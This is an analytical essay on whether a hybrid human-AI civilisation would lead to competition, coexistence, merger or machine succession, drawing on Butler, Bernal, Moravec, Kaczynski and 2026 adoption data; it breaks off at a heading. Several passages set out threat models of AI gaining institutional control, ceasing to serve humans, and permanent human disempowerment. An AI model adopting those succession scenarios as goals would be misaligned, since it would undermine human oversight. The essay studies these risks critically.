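# Would a civilisation of humans and machines compete with human society or absorb it? Long-run dependence on AI

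## What a hybrid human and machine civilisation is

A hybrid civilisation is a society in which humans and AI systems share the work of production, culture and government, so that neither could continue as before without the other. AI systems now do work in firms, media and public offices that only people could do a few years ago, and writers disagree about where this will lead in the long run. Some expect humans and machines to compete, some expect them to coexist or merge, and others expect machines to end up directing the future alone.

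The definition requires humans and machines to need each other. The machines' need is easy to see because, as OUPblog notes, AI exists for now only as information in hardware that humans build and maintain. The human need is harder to establish. Martin Hilbert, a communication researcher, argues in UC Davis' *Our Cyborg Future* that people already depend completely on technology. He suggests testing this by switching off your phone for a year, or trying to live without any digital payment, direct or indirect. You might survive, he says, but not as an integral part of modern society. That seems right about digital technology in general, but it doesn't show that people depend on AI, which is only one part of it. A country where most people use chatbots would not be a hybrid civilisation by this definition if every office and school could return to its older methods next month without losing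 much.

Writers often call the two parties "carbon" and "silicon". Carbon compounds make up living tissue and silicon is the main material of computer chips, so "carbon" stands for people (sometimes for all life) and "silicon" for computing machines. The terms describe only what each party is made of, not whether it is alive. *A New Form Of Life* (Haseltine, 2026) argues that AI is alive by any working definition that draws on biology. The terms also make people and machines sound more separate than they are. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learned from human writing and imitate people, which is why Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds* calls them chimeras.

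### Three kinds of hybrid

"Hybrid" can describe a society that uses AI, a society in which AI systems hold roles of their own, or a person who is part machine.

In a society that uses AI, the machine is a tool. A person gives it an instruction, judges the result and decides what to do with it. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) traces this view to early computing, when a program executed the steps its makers had specified and served human purposes only by obeying. The paper argues that this view fits present systems less and less, because how a learning system behaves also depends on its data and past interactions.

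An AI system holds a role when people or other machines routinely act on its decisions. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) tells a fictional story of how this might happen in a firm. The firm's AI spends a year producing advertisements from detailed human descriptions. It does this well, so the staff stop writing descriptions and just ask for a new campaign. The AI needs more freedom to carry out such open-ended requests, so the firm may give it access to bank accounts, control over other AIs, and power to hire and fire. Each step is small, which makes it hard to say when the AI stops being a tool and starts to hold a role. The distinction is especially hard to draw when a manager signs everything the system proposes without reading it. The system is still formally a tool, but it holds the role in practice because nobody else is deciding. Researchers in CBS News'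 *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* worry that human users could become thoughtless "approvers" in this way.

People who are part machine already exist. Noema gives the examples of people with embedded insulin pumps and cochlear implants, which enable hearing. Combining human and machine in one body need not change who runs a society. A country could have millions of implant wearers and still have humans in every public office, or it could let an AI run its tax office when none of its citizens wore an implant.

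### Four possible outcomes

Two populations compete when more of one leaves fewer resources for the other. CBS News illustrates this with an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co., whose owner likes the staff and would prefer to keep them. A rival installs robots that make hammers faster and at far lower cost. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner must buy the robots too or go out of business. People and robots are competing for paid work, since each factory job that goes to a robot is one fewer for a person. The pressure comes from another human firm, and the robots don't need to want anything.

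In coexistence, the human and machine populations both last and stay distinct. Suppose an AI system runs a hospital's appointments, and when a data centre fails, the engineers restore that system first because it has served the hospital well. The hospital gains a service, and the system gains a better chance of staying in use. Biologists use the term mutualism for a relation in which each population benefits from the other. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) builds a mathematical model around this kind of exchange. Two populations can also coexist without helping each other, if each leaves the other enough to live on.

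Absorption means that humans and AI systems become parts of one larger unit and lose some or all of their independence. The standard biological example is the complex cell that makes up animals and plants. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, this cell most likely arose when a bacterium united with a host from another group of microbes, the archaea. The ancestors of both could live and reproduce alone, but after the union their descendants could reproduce only as parts of the whole. Biologists call such a whole an evolutionary individual because natural selection acts on it as a single unit. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers whether humans are undergoing another transition of this kind or are close to one.

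Succession is the replacement of humans by machines as the beings that direct the future. Centauri Dreams' *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures* (2020) describes a peaceful version. Robots travel through space far more easily than people, so they reach other stars first and develop whole systems there, while biological species may stay confined to their home planets and habitats. Humans survive in this example but no longer shape most of what happens. Succession could also come about through human extinction, but it doesn't require it.

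These outcomes can occur together. Machines might compete with translators for work while they help surgeons, and some people might merge with their devices while their neighbours refuse. One outcome can also follow another, as when the ancestors of the complex cell lived separately before they joined. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems may benefit humans for as long as they need human help to recover from failures, then stop helping once they can recover alone. Under some conditions, the human population then dies out. A period of peaceful coexistence is therefore weak evidence about the end state. Competition among humans may also lead to succession without any contest between humans and machines. In Hendrycks' story, firms and states hand decisions to AI because they would otherwise lose to rivals that do.

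### Agents, alignment and labour share

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. For example, an agent told to fix the bugs in a program searches the code, changes it, runs tests and tries again, whereas a chatbot that suggests a correction to a line of code is only giving an answer. The difference matters because a system can hardly hold a role in an institution unless it can act.

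Alignment usually means how far a system does what humans want. The term can also apply to institutions, so a ministry that serves its officials at the public's expense is badly aligned. Lo and Zhao use the term more narrowly. In their model, an aligned AI instance (one running copy) spends some of its resources on a service to humans, while a "self-directed" instance spends everything on its own replication. Alignment in this sense always reduces the AI's immediate reproduction, and it doesn't involve a wish to be helpful.

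Labour share is the part of national income paid for human work. If an economy has an income of 100 and 60 goes to workers, the labour share is 60%. If machines then double total income to 200 and pay for work rises to 80, workers as a group are a third richer, but their share has fallen to 40%. People can therefore become better off while their share of national income falls, so an argument about living standards is not automatically an argument about labour share.

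### The three conditions for natural selection

Several arguments about the future of humans and machines treat AI systems as an evolving population. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals must differ (variation), they must resemble the individuals they derive from (inheritance), and different variants must spread at different rates (differential reproduction).

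A small example shows how the conditions work together. Two AI lineages start with equal numbers of copies. A lineage is a family of systems that inherit weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training recipe or policy from one another. In each round, two new copies replace each copy in the slow lineage, and three replace each copy in the fast one. The fast lineage's share rises from 50% to 60% after one round and to about 88% after five, even if no copy has the goal of spreading.

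The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to carry Darwinian reasoning beyond biology, expresses this in general form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is a trait, z̄ its average in the population, w the number of successors an individual leaves, and w̄ the average of w. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far z and w rise together, and E is an average over individuals. The Δz in the last term is the difference between successors and the individual they came from. If the trait is 1 for the fast lineage and 0 for the slow one, the covariance is 0.25 and w̄ is 2.5, which gives the rise of 0.1 in the first round. If all copies were alike, or all spread equally fast, the covariance would be zero. If successors bore no resemblance to their predecessors, the last term would cancel the first.

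Whether AI systems meet the conditions is disputed. Hendrycks thinks they easily will, because developers build many different agents, base new ones on old ones, and copy the successful designs. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) objects that heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI, since many models are monolithic and cannot generate variants of themselves. This is a fair point about one model, but it is weaker when applied to the whole industry, where developers supply the variation by training the next model differently.

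Who does the selecting matters more. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), humans will at least initially decide which systems receive computing resources, and hence which lineages grow. This is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the same contrast between human-controlled "breeder" settings and open "ecosystem" settings especially useful, but want regulators to have measurable thresholds for telling when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. Researchers disagree about how near the open setting is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) report that their critic agrees that uncontrolled AI evolution is a grave threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. They answer that uncertainty is no reason to postpone precautions.

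### How far AI is embedded in late 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. CTV News reported that later in the year OpenAI announced its models had reached more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses.

The longest series on business use of AI comes from a US Census Bureau survey. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 3.7% of firms said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% said so by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. In responses from 19 October to 1 November 2026, 24.2% of employer businesses said yes, 61.9% said no and 13.9% did not know, up from 9.6% in the previous round, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know'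 Whether They Use AI*. The survey had by then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", the US government's new official term, but nobody has shown that the new wording caused the rise in "do not know" answers. Goldman Sachs, using the same survey, put adoption at 25% on 1 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026).

The usual measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon, which is the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR's original plot showed it doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable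 Tasks* (2026). An update in November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that capabilities were still rising fast but becoming harder to measure. Estimates of the doubling time are more reliable than estimates of the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

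Success rates are lower in everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working on their own completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes such data as proof that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. The gap is real, and it is partly due to the kind of task. METR found models weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. But OpenAI's rates were only 23% and 13% in March, so progress on messier work is also fast.

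None of these figures measures dependence. A depends on B to the extent that A needs what B supplies and cannot get it elsewhere without serious hardship, and a count of users doesn't show whether they have alternatives. It counts someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as someone who could no longer do their job without one. The business survey has the same limit, and it may also miss indirect reliance, because a shop that truthfully answers "no" may have a bank or supplier that could not operate without AI. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% of firms in the survey's November 2025 to February 2026 supplement reported that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. That result could mean that firms could easily drop AI, or that AI has taken over tasks while the staff stayed on and slowly forgot how to do them. Time horizons measure only what machines can do,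 so they don't show which tasks people can still do.

A better measure of dependence would be what it would take to stop using AI. OpenAI came close to measuring this when it asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These are stated preferences from people at a company that builds the agents, and none of them actually had to give up the agents.

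## How futurists have framed the relation between humans and machines

The first writers to ask what people would lose by giving up machines had steam engines in mind. Later writers have predicted servitude, war, obsolescence and partnership, mostly by extrapolating from the machines of their own day. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) sort 150 years of such predictions by what evolving machines would mean for humanity, and suggest that current debates could benefit from knowing this history.

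### Keepers of the machines

On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". According to Butler's preface to *Erewhon*, the letter was the first part of that novel he wrote. *Erewhon* (1872) describes an isolated country whose people destroyed their more recent machines after reading a treatise against them. Both texts are satirical, so Butler's own opinion is hard to determine, but the reasoning is very close to modern arguments about AI.

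The argument starts from how fast machines change. They have changed more in a few centuries than animals and plants have in ages, and their usefulness to people plays the role that natural selection plays for living things. *Erewhon* includes a treatise whose fictional writer fears no existing machine, only the rate at which machines are turning into something else. Competition among people drives this change. The chapter *The Machines* argues that machines can't struggle with one another, so people do it for them, and anyone who neglects to adopt the better machine falls behind. The same pressure forces the owner of Hammer Co. to buy robots.

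The treatise argues that people may be part of the machines' reproductive system, just as the bumblebee is part of red clover's. It points out that clover can't reproduce without the bee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. This is a good answer to the objection that machines don't reproduce, because Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't depend on who does the copying.

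Butler expects people to end up living with machines as horses and dogs live with people. In the letter in The Press, he conjectures that machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build, fuel and repair them. But in the letter machines depend entirely on people only until they can reproduce unaided, and in *The Machines* people need not worry so long as they remain "in any way profitable to the machines". In 1863 the letter-writer offers the argument as a reasonable supposition, but in 1872 Butler attributes it to complacent people with whom the treatise's author has "nothing in common".

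The weak step in Butler's argument is from machines needing humans to machines treating them kindly. He supports it with farm animals, claiming that the human taste for meat has made them happier on the whole. Battery hens are a counterexample. A farmer who needs a hen's eggs keeps her alive and fed, but in a cage whose size depends on what eggs cost to produce. The farmer's need protects her welfare only where it affects output, and even that protection ends once a substitute arrives, as it did for working horses when tractors and lorries became cheap. A later section describes a modern test of Butler's conjecture.

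Butler's account of giving up machines has held up better. According to the treatise in *The Machines*, steam power had allowed the population to grow, so rather than returning people to life before steam, its sudden loss would be like doubling the population with no extra food. Giving up a system therefore does more harm as a society grows around it. The letter in The Press goes further and treats people's inability to destroy their machines as proof that they already serve them. But dependence doesn't prove servitude, since a large city can't survive without its sewers but isn't governed by them. The Erewhonians eventually destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, and the civil wars that follow nearly ruin the country.

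### A humanity that divides

Butler writes as if all people would face the machines as one group. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal gave about even odds that humanity would instead divide, with some people exchanging most of their bodies for machinery and becoming virtually a new species.

Bernal argues that once production meets everyone's bodily needs, most people will be content to enjoy themselves and leave the running of society to experts. Scientists and like-minded technicians, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, will gain enough money and independence to carry out their largest experiments, even on themselves, without consulting anyone. A mechanised body needs little oxygen or food, so it suits space better than an organic one. Bernal also imagines these beings joining their minds so closely that the individual self begins to weaken.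 He expects everyone else to notice the change too late to do anything about it.

Bernal considers two possible outcomes for the people who remain unaltered. If there isn't room for both kinds, the better organised will reduce the numbers of the others until they are no longer a serious inconvenience. If the altered people leave for space, the unaltered keep the Earth as a "human zoo", managed so well that they don't know anyone is observing them.

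Bernal also raised the best objections to the idea that scientists would split off from the rest of humanity. Earlier aristocracies never split off permanently, because they differed only superficially from everyone else and their advantages spread. Scientists also need other people, since laboratories employ more and more routine workers and theory requires first-class minds from the whole population. They are emotionally attached to the rest of humanity as well. Bernal expected these ties to weaken as scientists came to control large funds and education taught everyone else to put scientific values first. The split he described therefore depends on a minority no longer needing the majority. Machines that did both the routine work and the original research would end that need more directly than surgery, and the minority could then be whoever owned the machines.

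The AI researcher Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War* (2008), expects humanity to divide over whether to build superior machines, which he calls artilects, short for artificial intellects. He had already described them as a coming political issue in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay he wrote in 1989. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, almost as a religious duty. "Terrans" want to prevent this because artilects might exterminate humanity. "Cyborgs" want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and Terrans regard them as no better than Cosmists.

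In Hugo de Garis's scenario, the logic of the first strike leads to war between people. Terrans believe that resistance will be hopeless once artilects exist, so they must act beforehand. Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves, which frightens the Terrans further. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, de Garis rejects the scenario of humans against machines because he expects people to become alarmed before the machines become very intelligent.

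The reasoning is coherent, but the evidence for its premises is thin. De Garis gets a death toll in the billions by extending a curve through only three points, the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). No war since 1945 has come near the last of these. His evidence for how deeply people would divide is a set of votes at the end of his talks, where audiences split between 40/60 and 60/40 on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. He adds that most people, himself included, feel torn. Ambivalent people will split about evenly if they have to answer yes or no, and an even split doesn't show that either side would kill the other. The war also requires that nobody can negotiate a limit on what gets built. De Garis thinks commercial momentum and military rivalry between the United States and China will make building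 very hard to stop. This is the strongest part of his case, because it doesn't depend on the votes or the curve.

### Machines that outgrow their makers

Machines could also surpass humans without a war. In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1990), a physicist and a lawyer, expected artificial organisms that could reproduce and evolve to appear within 50 to 100 years, because the economic incentives to make them were so strong.

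Farmer and Belin's main argument concerns the speed of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, offspring inherit their parents' genes but not the traits their parents acquired during life. The French naturalist Lamarck wrongly believed that animals pass on acquired traits too. Culture does pass them on, which is why it changes so much faster than bodies do. Artificial organisms would extend Lamarckian inheritance to the body, since a designer can read and rewrite the blueprint. Farmer and Belin imagine a giraffe that decides its offspring would do better with longer necks and engineers them that way. At first people would rewrite the blueprints for commercial ends, much as car makers revise their designs. Later the organisms could revise themselves. Once they match or exceed human abilities, they may compete with humans.

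The argument depends on whether humans lose control of the blueprint, which is the difference between Rana and Singh's "breeder" and "ecosystem" settings. In 1990, Farmer and Belin thought that computer viruses already had most of the properties of life, but random changes to a virus's code almost always broke it, so it couldn't evolve by itself. That obstacle is now smaller, because a neural network usually still works after small changes to its weights. Farmer and Belin's greatest fear was that people might be unable to dismantle self-reproducing weapons even after everyone had agreed to do so.

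Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put dates on the process. Moravec (1988), in *Mind children*, argued that advancing technology and economic competition would lead within decades to machines far more intelligent than people. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, then set out four generations of general-purpose robots, with their computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second):

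| Period | Power (MIPS) | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Moving about and handling everyday objects |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating an action before trying it |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning and understanding language |

Schedules like this one rest on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Farmer and Belin multiplied 10 billion neurons by 100 bits per second to get 10¹² bits per second. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave 10¹³ operations per second. De Garis counted connections instead of neurons and got 10¹⁶ bits per second. The units are not quite the same, but the highest figure is about 10,000 times the lowest. If computing power grows a thousandfold every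 20 years, as Moravec assumed, a 10,000-fold error moves the predicted date by only about 27 years.

Raw computing power was a good guide to when machines would become capable, but not to which abilities they would gain first. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have enough power to match the brain in the 2020s, and a good home graphics card now exceeds his 1993 figure. But universal robots did not spread through factories and homes by 2010, as he had predicted. He also expected robots to understand language only in the 2030s, helped by detailed simulations of the physical world, whereas today's models learned it from text, without bodies.

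The Futurist (1999) summarises Moravec's forecast for humans as a long, idyllic retirement that could start by 2050, although people might have the status of pets or of animals in a nature preserve. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec explains that the state would pay for this retirement by taxing companies. It would lower the retirement age in steps as automation pushed each age group out of work, until people retired at birth. A prediction recorded by Elon University describes the same money as lifetime social-security payments for everyone.

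Moravec's plan to support retired humans by taxing companies assumes that people can still collect the tax when the companies' machines surpass them in every respect. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) is confident because he expects intelligent machines to learn human skills and to "share our goals and values", which is why he calls them children of our minds. The pension is probably safe if the machines do share those values, but otherwise retired humans will be relying on a law they have no power to enforce.

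The economist Robin Hanson describes a harsher market in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone builds human-level AI in another way. These emulations, or "ems", can do any mental work a person can, and copying one costs little more than the hardware it runs on. Firms make copies as long as an em earns more than it costs, so wages fall towards the price of running one. Ordinary humans can't live on such wages. They depend on the land, shares and other assets they already owned, whose value grows very fast because the economy doubles within weeks or months. People without assets depend on insurance or charity. Hanson's assumption hasn't held so far, since nobody has emulated a human brain and AI has advanced by other means. But the wage argument depends only on workers being cheap to copy, so it also applies to any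 AI that can fully replace a person.

In *On the Future* (2018), the astronomer Martin Rees argues that chemistry limits the size and speed of organic brains, while electronic ones have far more room to grow and don't need a planet with an atmosphere. He concludes that human intelligence may be a brief phase before a much longer inorganic one. The argument is strong for deep space, where people can hardly live, but weaker for Earth, where organic life is well adapted and being better suited to a vacuum is no advantage.

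### Partnership and merger

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) started, like Butler, from an insect and a plant. The fig tree can't reproduce without a particular wasp, and the wasp's larva feeds inside the fig. Licklider wanted people and computers to form a similar partnership. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between. He distinguished this from the "mechanically extended man", where the machine is only a better arm or eye, and the "humanly extended machine", where people are there mainly to help the machine by doing whatever engineers failed to automate.

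Licklider's evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, for instance by plotting graphs or converting other people's measurements into comparable units. As he admitted, a single subject who is also the experimenter proves little, but few researchers would find the result surprising.

Licklider's partnership between people and computers relied on complementary abilities. Computers in 1960 were fast, accurate and rigid, while people were slow and flexible. That division is much less clear now that AI agents choose their own steps and write their own programs. Licklider anticipated this change, writing that people would set the goals "at least in the early years" and conceding that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. He allowed 5 years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, adding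 that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He therefore agreed with Moravec about the long-term direction, but he expected a period of symbiosis first, which would be the most creative in human history.

If humans and machines merged, the question of who leads would not arise. *Erewhon* already contains this idea. The only serious reply to the treatise, in *The Machines*, describes machines as limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view machines can't replace humanity, because they are part of it. Butler has the writer add that only millionaires possess a full set of limbs, which makes this extended humanity as unequal as the divided humanity Bernal describes.

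In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029 and expected people to connect their brains to computers through microscopic machines in the bloodstream. He predicted that by 2045 the non-biological part of human intelligence would be vastly more powerful than the biological part. De Garis, who discussed the subject with Kurzweil in a BBC programme, describes him as the more optimistic of the two.

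Kurzweil's premise of exponential growth casts doubt on the idea that makes the merger appealing, that nobody gets left behind. Suppose the biological and artificial parts of a person's mind start out equally powerful, and the artificial part doubles in power every year. After ten years it is 1,024 times as powerful as the brain, which then supplies about a thousandth of the total. The person may feel like the same person throughout, as people do while growing up. But an outsider might struggle to tell the result from a machine that remembers having been human, which is why de Garis expects Terrans to treat Cyborgs as enemies.

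The British scientist James Lovelock describes a partnership in which neither humans nor machines need to merge or lead. He was known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help keep the Earth's surface fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019) he predicts electronic beings that think thousands of times faster than people, and he expects them to regard people much as people regard plants. The Sun is slowly growing hotter, and living things help keep the planet cool. Electronic life would also fail on a very hot Earth, so Lovelock concludes that it would have to help preserve the living planet.

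This conclusion offers humans less protection than it appears to, because plants, soils and ocean microbes do most of the cooling and did so for billions of years before humans existed. Machines with the motive Lovelock describes would look after forests and plankton, but they could do so without people, and might even see industrial society as a threat to their cooling system. They might also find substitutes for natural cooling, such as shades in orbit, or leave Earth. Farmer and Belin point out that machines need neither oxygen nor water and can run on sunlight, which makes space a favourable place for them.

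### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Whether machines will keep needing people, or a cool planet, and how long the partnership Licklider hoped for would last are engineering questions, and the answers may change as machines improve. Whether people could still give up machines depends on politics and on how hard it would be to live without them, and the writers' guesses are weakest on this question. Butler's letter-writer suspects in 1863 that it is already too late, while in *Erewhon* a whole country gives them up.

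In *The Machines*, the treatise's author and his opponents both expect humans to be comfortable but inferior to machines, and they disagree about whether that future is acceptable. His opponents ask why anyone should refuse better food and clothing merely because machines gain even more. He answers that he is horrified by the thought of anything surpassing his race, and that he would lose all self-respect if he learned that his remotest ancestors had not been human. Butler's readers had just learned from Darwin that their own remotest ancestors were not human. The joke suggests that horror at non-human descendants may be no better founded than horror at non-human ancestors. Farmer and Belin make the same point seriously when they say that shunning artificial life without deeper thought "reflects a shallow anthropocentrism". A later section examines the moral question of whether machine heirs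 would be a loss.

In practice, disputes about what machines will do are hard to separate from disputes about what would be good. In de Garis's account, Cosmists and Terrans weigh human survival differently against the creation of a higher form of being, so they could agree on the exact probability that artilects would exterminate humanity and still disagree about whether to build them. In *Robot*, by contrast, Moravec is glad to see machine heirs take over largely because he expects them to carry on human goals and values. Someone who shared his ideals but doubted that prediction would have good reason to side with the Terrans.

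## What dependence is and when it can be undone

Dependence combines need with a lack of alternatives. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) based a sociological theory of power on these two conditions. He proposed that A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants something that B helps to provide, and falls with how easily A could get it elsewhere. The drawbacks of the alternatives also matter. An employee with other job offers depends less on the current employer if the new jobs are nearby than if they require a long commute.

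Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and argued that it equals B's dependence on A:

P_AB = D_BA

On this view, power belongs to a relation, not to a person or group. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with and therefore take turns. When one of them befriends a new neighbour, the other slowly loses influence, despite being as good a playmate as before. An AI company's first customer loses influence in the same way when the company finds a thousand more. But mutual dependence doesn't cancel power. If a break would hurt both parties badly, each can demand a lot from the other, though neither has an advantage.

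The equation needs care when B is a machine, because power in this sense requires the ability to make demands. Dependence on a power grid gives power to the company that runs it, since the grid itself can't demand anything. Dependence on an AI system likewise gives power first to whoever can withdraw or change the system, usually its developer, the owner of the data centre or a government. The system itself would gain power only if it could set conditions for its own service.

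### Exit cost

In *Power and interdependence*, the political scientists Keohane and Nye (2012) distinguish two ways a country can suffer from its ties to others. Sensitivity is the harm an outside change does before the country has altered its policies, and vulnerability is the harm that remains once it has. *Interdependence in World Politics*, a set of study notes, relates vulnerability to the availability and cost of alternatives, which is also Emerson's second condition.

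Suppose a hospital loses the AI system that reads its scans. It spends £200,000 on recruiting radiologists, loses £50,000 a week for ten weeks while they settle in, and from then on pays £5,000 a week more than it did with AI. Its sensitivity is £50,000 a week and its vulnerability £5,000. The exit cost is what it costs to stop relying on the system, and over a period of H weeks it comes to

C = S + L·T + V·(H − T)

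where S is the one-off cost, L the weekly loss during T weeks of adjustment, and V the weekly loss after that. Over two years this hospital pays £1.17 million. A second hospital spends the same on recruitment but finds no radiologists, so it goes on losing £50,000 a week and pays £5.4 million. In the first week nobody could have told the two hospitals apart. The formula leaves out harm to patients, which may matter more than the money.

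A claim that people depend on AI therefore raises four questions: how essential the service is, what could replace it, how difficult or expensive it would be to leave, and whether the supplier also needs its users.

### Hard cases

A society can depend almost completely on a technology without depending much on any one producer of it. Electricity has no substitute for most of its uses, and giving it up would be ruinous, but a household can often change its supplier and a grid can usually lose one power station without a blackout. The same distinction applies to AI, so anyone making a claim about dependence on it needs to specify whether they mean one model, one company or the whole technology.

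A patient under general anaesthetic can't object and may need someone else to keep them breathing, so the anaesthetist has enormous power by Emerson's equation. Patients accept this because they consent beforehand, it lasts a few hours, and the team ends it as soon as the operation is over. Other people also limit what the anaesthetist can do. Emerson's example of such limits is a university dean, who can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports that demand. The faculty would side with the lecturer if the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car. Deep dependence can therefore be safe and temporary, provided someone outside the relation can step in.

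Society depends on navigation satellites mostly in ways that a survey of drivers would miss. A driver who loses the signal can follow road signs or ask for directions, but phone networks, power grids and banks also use the signals to keep their clocks in step, and few of their customers know this.

Suppose AI agents have written and maintained a firm's software for three years, so none of its staff can follow the code. The firm could probably switch to another company's agents fairly quickly, because the new agents could read the code too. Doing without agents altogether would mean paying programmers to learn the code or rewrite it, and that cost grows as the agents add more code. When OpenAI's researchers said what they would trade to keep their coding agents, they were considering only three months without them. Three months leaves little time to adjust, so their answer is closer to a measure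 of sensitivity than of vulnerability.

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. Its builders left full instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only part of them, and nobody understands the whole Machine. When faults appear in the music and the bathwater begins to smell, people complain and then get used to it. Emerson calls this "cost reduction": people change their values so that meeting a demand hurts less, but they remain as dependent as before. Eventually the Machine stops and its inhabitants die. The Machine also depended on people for repairs, but this mutual dependence doesn't save them because they no longer know how to repair it.

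### The drift argument

Forster says little about how people came to rely on the Machine so completely. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, later explained in more detail how people could come to depend on machines. Joy (2000) quoted his argument in *Why the future doesn't need us*, taking it from a book by Kurzweil that names Kaczynski only on the page after the passage. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and wounded many others. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, called the bombings murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning.

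Kaczynski doesn't expect people to hand over power deliberately or machines to seize it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Machines become able to do everything better than people, including making decisions.
2. People let machines make more and more decisions, because the results are better.
3. Society becomes so complex that people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running.
4. Switching the machines off would then "amount to suicide".
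5. People therefore have no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions.

Kaczynski only supposes that machines will surpass people, and asks what would follow. People would then plausibly delegate decisions whose results are easy to score, such as the route of a delivery van. They may be slower to delegate decisions where they disagree about what a better result is, such as prison sentences. Competition could push them to delegate those too, as it pushed the owner of Hammer Co. to buy robots. The growth in complexity is also plausible, and machines can cause it themselves, as they do in the firm whose code nobody can read. Societies have already come to rely on electricity so much that they can't safely switch it off.

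The argument is weakest in its last step, from being unable to switch the machines off to having to accept everything they decide. A country that can't live without electricity can still close a dangerous power station, cap prices or change who runs the grid. People who depend on AI could similarly reject one decision, replace one system with another, or stop using AI for one task at a time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a related point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

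A defender of Kaczynski could reply that these options are of little use if nobody can tell a good decision from a bad one. This is partly right. Judging a result is often easier than producing it, and a passenger who can't fly a plane can still notice that it has landed in the wrong city. But some results take decades to appear, and people might learn of others only from the machines' own reports. Replacing one system with another also achieves little if both make the same mistakes. Kaczynski's argument therefore succeeds only if people lose the ability to judge and replace the machines as well as the ability to do the machines' work. A later section discusses whether that would amount to a loss of control.

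Gradual change makes such a loss easier to miss. When Joy put these worries to the computer architect Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. In Emerson's terms, getting used to them is cost reduction, which makes dependence more comfortable but no easier to end.

### Evidence on skill loss

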